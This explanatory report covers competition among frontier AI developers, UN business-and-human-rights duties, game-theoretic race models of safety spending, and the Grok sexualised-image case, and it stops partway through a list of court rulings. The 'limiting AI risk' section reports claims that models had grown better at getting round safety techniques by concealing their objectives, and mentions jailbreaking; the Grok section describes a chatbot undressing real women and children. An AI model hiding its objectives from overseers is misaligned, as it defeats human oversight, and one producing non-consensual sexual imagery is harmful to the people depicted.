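# Competition between AI companies: its effects on human rights and on cooperation to limit AI risk

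## The companies, the rights at stake and the limits in question

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems compete for customers, investors, skilled staff and government contracts. Critics argue that this rivalry leads companies to launch products before anyone has checked how the products affect people, to spend less on safety, and to refuse limits on dangerous work that each company might accept if the others did. One remedy would be for the companies to agree on limits together, but agreements between rivals have caused harm in the past, and many countries restrict them by law.

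### The companies and what they compete for

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones in December 2026 are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic was ahead in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), though Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out was one reason to think the lead might not last. Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train large models.

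*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) draws on the prospectus the company published before its first public sale of shares. Anthropic's revenue for the three months to September 30 was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times the figure of a year before, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The comparison is rough because the two companies have historically counted revenue in different ways.

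Investors expect much more growth. Anthropic's market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, and SpaceX's was about $1.95 trillion, including its rocket and satellite businesses, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

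A single poor release can interrupt the growth on which all this depends. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that this was about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for, largely because its new model, GPT-6.2, had disappointed customers. Anthropic had a slow quarter just before, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, attributes partly to the quality of the models. His account in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers four Anthropic models released around that quarter, including three successive versions of Opus (4.7, 4.8 and 5), and an impressive rival from OpenAI. Companies release new versions that often, and customers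 can compare them and switch.

About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reach many of their business customers through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so Google distributes its competitors' products. Between the second and third quarters, price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Nolan sees this as a possible sign that competitors are cutting prices.

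Staff are so scarce that Meta hired one Apple engineer with a pay package of more than $200 million, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Government business can also depend on a company's willingness to drop its own restrictions. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of it, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

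Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. It is unclear how much this structure restrains the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body, and reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

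### What companies owe the people they affect

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* is the most widely used statement of what a business owes to people outside it. It contains 31 principles with commentary, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed it in June 2011. The principles apply to all companies, regardless of size or industry, and rest on three ideas.

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, companies among them, through laws, regulation, investigation and punishment.
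- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights: to avoid infringing them and to deal with the harm they are involved in. This holds even where the local state is unable or unwilling to protect anyone, and it goes beyond obeying national law.
- People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to an effective remedy, through courts or through other complaint procedures, including ones that the company runs itself.

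How much a company must do depends on its part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop. If it contributes, it should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its power to change the behaviour of whoever else is responsible. If it does neither, but a business partner causes harm directly linked to the company's products, it should use what leverage it has, gain more if it can, and consider ending the relationship if it can't.

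The document does not mention AI, but its distinctions apply fairly well to AI developers. A developer whose chatbot exposes users' private conversations causes a harm. A developer contributes to a harm if it tailors a hiring system for an employer, knowing that the system marks down older applicants. When a customer secretly uses a general-purpose model to track dissidents, the harm is probably only linked to the developer's product. The boundary between contributing and being linked is hard to draw for a product with so many uses, and much of the argument about AI companies' responsibilities concerns that boundary.

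A company should carry out human rights due diligence to find out which of these situations it is in. This is a continuing, four-step process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm the company does to people's rights.

1. Assess actual and possible harm, with expert help and in consultation with the people who may suffer it.
2. Act on the findings. Someone with enough authority has to be responsible, and there has to be a budget.
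3. Track whether the response works, using figures as well as feedback from the people affected.
4. Communicate what the company has done. Where the risk of severe harm exists, this means formal public reporting.

These steps are accompanied by a public policy commitment, approved by the company's top leadership, and a process for remedying any harm the company has caused or contributed to.

Under the United Nations text, even a company in a hurry should start due diligence as early as possible in a new activity and make a fresh assessment before major decisions such as a product launch. It must consider risks to people, not just risks to the company. Good works elsewhere do not make up for a failure to respect human rights, so a developer could not set its contribution to medical research against harm to children. If a company cannot address every harm at once, it should begin with the most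 severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they reach and whether they can be undone.

The Principles do not legally bind companies. They create no new obligations in international law, and the responsibility to respect rights is separate from legal liability, which national law mostly decides. States' duty to protect, by contrast, restates obligations they already have. Some governments have since required due diligence by law. Elsewhere, a developer that skips it faces criticism and perhaps a lawsuit under some other rule, while a competitor that does it properly bears the cost and the delay.

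### The rights that AI products touch

For the United Nations, the rights in question are at a minimum those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two international covenants that turned it into treaty law, and the core labour standards of the International Labour Organization. AI products can affect nearly all of them. Five come up most often:

- Privacy: a government uses a model to search a whole population's messages for signs of dissent.
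- Equality: an automated system for awarding benefits turns down one ethnic group more often than others in the same need.
- Children's rights: an image generator turns a school photograph into a sexual picture.
- Fair working conditions: a contractor pays people very little to sort through violent material so that a model can learn to recognise it.
- Life and liberty: an autonomous weapon kills someone whom no human chose as a target, or a false face-recognition match puts an innocent person in a cell.

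Writers on AI often treat such harms and catastrophic risk as separate subjects. Felstead, for example, mentions bias, data rights and surveillance in a single sentence as ethical questions, then moves on to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human oversight. Both subjects concern human rights, though separating them is convenient. An AI-assisted attack that killed thousands would harm the right to life, and would rank first on the test of severity above. In practice, the two differ in their evidence. Sexual images and wrongful arrests leave identifiable victims, while the case about catastrophe rests largely on tests, near misses and argument.

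### What limiting AI risk involves

Limiting AI risk covers four sorts of work, and each costs a developer something.

Before a company releases a model, testers inside or outside the company try to find out what it can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many developers publish a safety framework, a statement of which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Testing takes staff, computing power and, above all, time between finishing a model and selling it.

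Safeguards against misuse are the refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop customers from using a model to do harm. They fail when a user finds wording that gets round them, a practice called jailbreaking, and they also annoy legitimate customers whose requests look suspicious. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that criminals and other bad actors had already used AI in high-profile attacks to find weaknesses in software, write malware and avoid detection.

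Keeping control of AI agents is a newer task. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a company's own code. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could damage the work meant to detect it. The company also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their makers intend) might decline.

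It is hard to know how much weight to give these statements. A company has a legal incentive to list every danger it can think of in a prospectus, since investors can sue over the ones it left out. Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal business. The remark about measurement seems the most informative, because a company gains little by telling investors that its tests may be getting less reliable.

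Finally, a developer can delay a model, sell it only to selected customers, or decide not to build it. Of these limits on AI development, withholding a model puts a company at the greatest disadvantage in a race. A company that withholds its best model chooses something like the two flat months that OpenAI had by accident, and it can't be sure that a rival won't release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

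### Four kinds of cooperation between rivals

That last worry is the main argument for developers to act together. Felstead lists several ways they could do this, including pooling computing power for safety work. Four kinds are enough for most purposes, and they differ greatly in how much they interfere with competition.

Sharing information is the mildest form of cooperation. Companies tell one another about safety techniques, accidents and near misses so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes. They share some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but few details of how it works are public. Sharing information could harm competition if companies also begin to discuss prices and launch dates.

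Companies can cooperate more closely by testing each other's models. A company's own testers tend to miss the same problems as its developers, while a competitor's testers have a strong incentive to find them. OpenAI and Anthropic piloted this kind of testing in 2025. However, it also lets a rival study closely how a model behaves.

Setting common standards means agreeing on what every developer should test for, how, and what counts as a pass. Good standards raise the minimum for everyone. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, objects that voluntary codes are only as strong as their weakest member and that nobody enforces them. Standards can also do harm if large companies write requirements that small ones can't afford to meet.

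Agreements to limit development include a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop certain work when a stated condition is met (a model fails a particular safety test, say), and pacing, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without halting development. Their appeal is that no developer loses ground to the others by being careful. After the calls in September 2026 to slow down, Anthropic was prepared, on Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, to accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access) even if no other company did, but to slow down only if the whole industry did.

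### The central question

Competitors who agree to make less of something, or to make it later, are doing what a cartel does. Antitrust law, which in the United States starts from the Sherman Act of 1890, exists because such agreements usually harm people by raising prices, delaying better products and keeping newcomers out. The worry has some substance in AI. Brookings points out that a handful of companies control the most advanced models and depend on markets for cloud services and chips that are already concentrated. The $600 million that Anthropic gave up in one quarter through lower prices and discounts went to its customers, and an understanding between developers could end such savings.

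The United Nations text is slightly more favourable to cooperation. It suggests collaborating with others as one way for a company to prevent a harm when it lacks the leverage to do so alone. It also says that joint industry initiatives should give the people affected a way to complain when members break their commitments, a condition that discussions of AI safety tend to leave out.

Brookings hopes to preserve both competition and safety by allowing cooperation on safety so long as it does not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition. With care, the first three kinds of cooperation can probably meet that test. An agreement to limit development can't, because its purpose is to reduce or delay output. Anyone defending such an agreement therefore has to show that rivalry causes the harm, and that the agreement would harm people less than the rivalry does.

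## Why a company in a race spends less on safety

Two companies that would both prefer a careful industry can still become careless, even if their managers are neither greedy nor foolish. This can happen because neither company controls what the other does. A small game with invented numbers shows how it happens and when it doesn't.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are each building a new AI system, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 100. Each can test its system fully or cut testing short. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one cuts testing short, the time it saves raises its chance to 80 percent. But if the winner cut testing short, there is a 20 percent chance of an accident that destroys the prize and costs each firm a further amount D, set here at 20.

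If both firms are cautious, each expects half of the 100 prize, or 50. If only one cuts testing, it wins 80 percent of the time. Each win is worth 76 on average (an 80 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 20), so it expects 60.8. Its careful rival wins the other 20 percent of the time, for an expected gain of 20, but loses 3.2 on average to the other firm's accidents, leaving 16.8. If both cut testing, each expects 40 from the prize and loses 4 on average to accidents, leaving 36.

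| One firm's expected payoff (D = 20) | Rival is cautious | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 50 | 16.8 |
| Firm cuts testing | 60.8 | 36 |

A firm does better by cutting safety spending whatever its rival does, because the bottom figure in each column of the table is the larger one. Both firms therefore cut and get 36 each, although they would have got 50 each if neither had cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful doesn't solve it, because a firm that believed its rival's promise would gain 10.8 by breaking its own.

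The result depends on D. Against a cautious rival, a firm that cuts expects 64 − 0.16D, which is more than 50 as long as D is below 87.5. Against a rival that cuts, it expects 40 − 0.2D from cutting and 20 − 0.16D from caution, so cutting is better until D reaches 500. That gives three ranges:

- Below 87.5, cutting always pays, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- From 87.5 to 500, each firm does best by matching the other. This is an assurance game, in which a firm prefers caution if it is confident enough that its rival will be cautious too.
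- Above 500, caution always pays.

In the middle range, how sure a firm must be that its rival will be careful also depends on D. When D is 100, the firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to be careful. When D is 200, that threshold falls to 40 percent.

In the middle range, both firms can stay in the race even though they expect to lose money on it. If D is 250 and both cut testing, each expects to lose 10. A firm that returned to full testing alone would expect to lose 20, and one that left the race while the other kept cutting would expect to lose 50, because an accident would still hit it.

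In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find the same thing in a fuller model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing even though reaching AGI is, on average, bad for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This may be why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such executives could want regulation for selfish reasons, because a rule covering every firm would relieve the pressure on all of them.

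### Who pays for an accident

D includes only what an accident costs the two firms, such as lost customers, ruined equipment or a backlash against the industry. If the accident also did 10,000 worth of harm to the public, every figure in the table would stay the same. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. For example, if software that assesses people awaiting trial is biased, the defendants suffer more than the buyer. To study a bad case, they assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Still, a company that voluntarily takes harm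 to outsiders into account bears a cost that its rival may ignore.

The law can use damages or fines to make a firm take account of harm to outsiders, and the effect depends on which firm pays. In the game, both firms bear D, so a firm's own caution only partly protects it. Suppose D stays at 20 and a court makes the firm that caused the accident pay an extra sum. If that sum is above 67.5, caution is the best reply to a cautious rival. If it is above 192, caution is the best choice whatever the rival does, whereas a loss shared by both firms would have to exceed 500 to have the same effect. But a company can't pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the very largest disasters, as Askell and colleagues point out.

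### Racing to the precipice

A firm in the game above either tests fully or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be, and let the number of teams vary. Their model has five quantities:

- n, the number of teams.
- c, a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between zero and a maximum, μ.
- μ itself, which measures how much skill counts. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
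- s, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e, the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

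When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that slightly lowers its safety level, s, raises its chance of winning by the size of the reduction divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win. But the reduction also adds risk in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams take full precautions.

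In the model, more teams and more enmity both raise the danger. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams are completely safe, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers that chance to 20 percent.

Less intuitively, knowing more can raise the chance of disaster. With two teams, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance is zero when neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when each team knows both. In the last case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions.

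There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

Knowing how far along rivals are makes a race more dangerous only under some conditions. Where it does, cooperation can add to the risk, because companies that test each other's models gain this knowledge. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the rule for who wins, so that a higher score makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. Rivals who learn that they are far apart then feel less pressure to cut precautions, while rivals who learn that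 they are close cut them sharply. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead almost settles the race. The paper is about states and military technology, but the same two effects should apply to companies.

Openness looks even better when the competitors can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria, and at high risk, pacing is the only one. This is the same pattern as the three ranges of D.

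Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond to its rivals. Companies that release models every few months and watch each other closely are more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Openness about progress is therefore probably more useful than the 2013 model suggests, at least if one company's lead does not decide the whole contest.

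### How large the effect could be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between racing and coordination. In the model, three developers pass through a dangerous period that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each puts half of its computing power into more capable models, and the period lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximised the developers' own joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent.

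The gap has two causes. Each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each month it saves improves its odds of winning the prize at the others' expense. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they acted together.

If one developer alone slows to the common pace, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. The other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm's restraint. In their model, rivals slow down in response if the firm can convincingly commit to restraint. According to Gan, rivals' response depends on the size of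 the prize, and they might even speed up.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also leaves the risk high. In Gan's model, when every developer must raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the developers race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent.

None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of arriving early so that racing developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows only how strong competition would have to be to explain how fast companies move, not whether it is the explanation. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

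In most of the models, more competitors means less safety. In Gan's baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. This is a problem for anyone who also wants a competitive market. But these results cover only safety, not what people would pay for AI if two companies sold all of it.

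Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this logic on 338 people, who played a race game in pairs. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps forward and earned more immediately, but it raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end. For a player who always chose unsafe moves, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

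The results did not match the predictions that the two researchers had registered in advance. People facing a 90 percent risk made unsafe moves about as often as people facing a 60 percent risk, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. An unplanned analysis found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also made unsafe moves more often, though this pattern was statistically weaker. The experiment fits the idea that people cut corners because others do, but it needs to be repeated with that prediction registered in advance. It also can't show how a company's board would behave.

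### When companies cooperate, and when regulation helps

Askell and colleagues describe the choice with a simple inequality. Let p be the chance, in a company's view, that its rival will be careful. The company should be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is its payoff when both are careful, b when only it is careful, c when only the rival is careful, and d when both cut corners. In the first table these are 50, 16.8, 60.8 and 36. Five things make cooperation likelier:

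- High trust: a higher p.
- Shared upside: more to gain when everyone is careful (a higher a).
- Low exposure: less to lose by being careful alone (a higher b).
- Low advantage: less to gain by cheating on a careful rival (a lower c).
- Shared downside: a worse result when everyone cuts corners (a lower d).

Trust does not help with the figures in the first table, because a company does better by cutting safety spending at every value of p. Trust can be decisive only after the payoffs change enough to put the firms in an assurance game. Both trust and distrust then tend to reinforce themselves, since a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival a reason to do the same. Companies can also misjudge the payoffs. If one company thinks an accident would be mild, it expects to gain more from cheating, and a more worried rival has to allow for that.

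Askell and colleagues admit that cooperation in practice comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and that outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has kept an agreement. This last problem is why proposals for a pause emphasize verification so heavily.

Regulation changes the payoffs directly, but it does not always improve matters. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of developers who copy whatever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers work faster than safe ones, say 1.5 times as fast, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is large and close, there are three zones:

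- If the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, developers earn more on average when all of them are unsafe, because 1.5 times the chance of escaping a setback is more than 1. They choose to be unsafe, and forcing them to be safe would lower their average earnings.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would earn more if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78 percent, they choose safety without regulation.

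The finding is a fair warning against regulating blindly, but "better" here means higher average earnings for the developers themselves. Han and colleagues also looked at setbacks that hit every developer in the race and found that the zones remained. The model does not count harm to people outside the race. If it did, the range in which regulation helps would extend below 33 percent.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

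All of this depends on safety work slowing a company down. In the game, cutting testing raises a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. If it raised the chance only to 60 percent, a firm would do better by being cautious, whatever its rival did, even with D at 20. Askell and colleagues list several ways that caution burdens a company: it uses money and staff for testing, develops products more slowly, restricts them more, and decides not to build some profitable systems. They claim only that safety work contributes less to speed than other uses of the same money, not that it contributes nothing.

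The assumption that safety work slows a company down may be wrong for some kinds of safety work. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and also makes the model easier to sell. The assumption fits best when a company has a finished model and must decide whether to spend another month testing it.

Another assumption is that one company wins and the rest get nothing. If the winner got 60 and the runner-up 40, the first game would be an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that cut testing while its rival did not would expect 43.2, less than the 50 it would expect if both were cautious. In Gan's model, halving the weight given to arriving early also lowers the chance of catastrophe, from 75 to 49 percent.

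A company that enters the market early can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Later companies can copy its research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists cited by Askell and colleagues think the advantage of coming later is often larger. So far, the AI industry looks like a race with no finish line, in which customers switch to whichever company has the best model at the time. Cooperation is easier in such a race because a company that breaks an agreement has to deal with the others again. If AI sped up AI research so much that one company could get years ahead, the race would be closer to a one-time contest with a single prize, and companies would have less reason to keep their agreements.

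Buyers might also reward safety, which would give companies some of the incentive that law would otherwise have to provide. Askell and colleagues accept that this happens when customers can tell which product is safer. Customers mostly can't tell with AI. Even the developer may not know how a model will fail, and it is risky to wait and see which products cause accidents if the first accident could be a catastrophe. Felstead also accepts that there is some profit motive to build safe AI, but thinks fierce competition may distort it.

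These are arguments, not measurements of what customers do. A business will probably pay for a model that doesn't leak its files, because a leak would hurt the business itself. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Customers know just as little in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals. Drug companies also have strong reasons to hurry, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure stop them from racing to the bottom on safety.

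### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also raise standards, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". A company that publishes its safety techniques lets others adopt them, its good practices attract staff whom competitors also want, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

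Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. When such a candidate accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, he says, and people underestimate these pressures because they attract little attention. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and offers these pressures as a way to counteract it.

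In the game, recruitment adds a reward for caution. With D at 20, the reward would have to exceed 10.8 for a firm to stay careful beside a careful rival, and 19.2, about a fifth of the whole prize, for caution to be the better choice whatever the rival did. Skilled staff are scarce enough that they could be worth that much to a frontier developer. But the example comes from an interested party, and it does not name a practice or a company that changed its behaviour. It is most believable for practices that candidates can see and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing research. A competitor that would have to delay its best model for three months to match X may offer the candidate more money instead.

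Amodei himself raises an objection to the race to the top. The strategy works better for the leading company, because it can pull the others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, though it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record supports the strategy.

In the fully informed version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions, so a responsible company has a reason to want to be in front. But it usually has to move fast to get there, which gives the companies behind it more reason to hurry. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves. Whether a careful leader makes the industry safer depends on whether other companies copy its precautions faster than the pressure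 to hurry spreads, and nobody has measured either.

Critics doubt that the leading company would stay cautious if caution seriously conflicted with its business. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's September essay, which called for slower development. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. He argues that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. That is a reason to check them carefully, though a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still make everyone safer.

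Amodei no longer relies only on his company's example. In the November essay, he also asks for legislation to limit how fast companies develop AI, a limit that his own company's restraint could not impose on the rest of the industry.

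## Rushed consumer products: privacy, children and sexual images

If rivalry makes companies careless, consumer apps are a good place to look for the effects, because users can easily switch. A company would respond to a rival's launch or a loss of users by dropping a protection that would delay its own product or make it less engaging, and the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision. A real case supports this account only if there is evidence that rivals drove the decision, that a workable protection was available, and that the harm occurred, and few cases have strong evidence of all three.

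### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available in its own app and on X, the social network that belongs to the same group, where anyone can write to Grok's public account and get a public answer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the findings of an inquiry under Canada's privacy law for companies, gives the timeline. Grok could make pictures from August 2024. By about April 2025 users could ask the public account to edit them, and in July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving the face of the person in the original. Just before Christmas the company added a button for editing pictures on X, including other people's. Within days, users were getting Grok to undress real women and children in pictures.

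There are three main counts of the images:

- The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 images and judged 65 percent to be sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate of about 3 million in all. The Center put the number that appeared to show children at 23,000.
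- AI Forensics, another nonprofit, examined 20,000 images from the last week of December. According to Fortune (2026), 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger, including 30 of young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

The 23,000 figure is based on only about 100 images in the Center's sample, so it is much less precise than the total. "Sexualised" also covers pictures of adults in bikinis, which those adults may have requested themselves. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. The Canadian office took no position on the numbers, but it concluded that there were sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, partly because the companies did not deny it.

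*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* provides the best evidence that xAI was trying to catch up. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. Grok sat dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps, which bothered Musk. During 2025 he pressed staff to make it more popular and championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to it. The rules on sexual material loosened in the same period. xAI had originally advised staff on several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer, one person who worked on the image generator had heard that it was fine to label AI-made nudes.

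Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). But both states rely heavily on press investigations, so their suits add little independent evidence about motive.

Musk also had a personal motive for loosening Grok's rules. A source with knowledge of xAI told CNN that he had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok, so he might have loosened them even without competitors. This motive is hard to separate from the competitive one, because he pitched Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards. No rival's launch set a deadline, so if competition was responsible, it mainly gave xAI a reason to stand out and only secondarily a reason to hurry.

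Protections were available, since competitors used them. The biggest AI companies have typically put strict limits on making or editing images, to prevent child abuse material and fakes of celebrities. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a class action that alleges that Google and OpenAI filter sexual and abusive content out of their training data and that xAI does not. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images. The company had assessed the privacy risks of its previous image model, but Pixel Envy's *No Privacy Impact Assessment Was Conducted of Grok Imagine Until After Launch* reports that it assessed the new one only after releasing it. The UN Guiding Principles call for a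 new assessment before a launch.

Google and OpenAI competed in the same market and kept their limits, so rivalry alone can't explain what xAI did. The case better fits the narrower idea that companies take more risks when they are behind, as players tended to do in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

By December 2026, regulators and courts had reached very different points:

- In the Netherlands, a court ordered xAI on March 26 to stop Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their consent. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the penalty as €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. xAI had argued, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users did.
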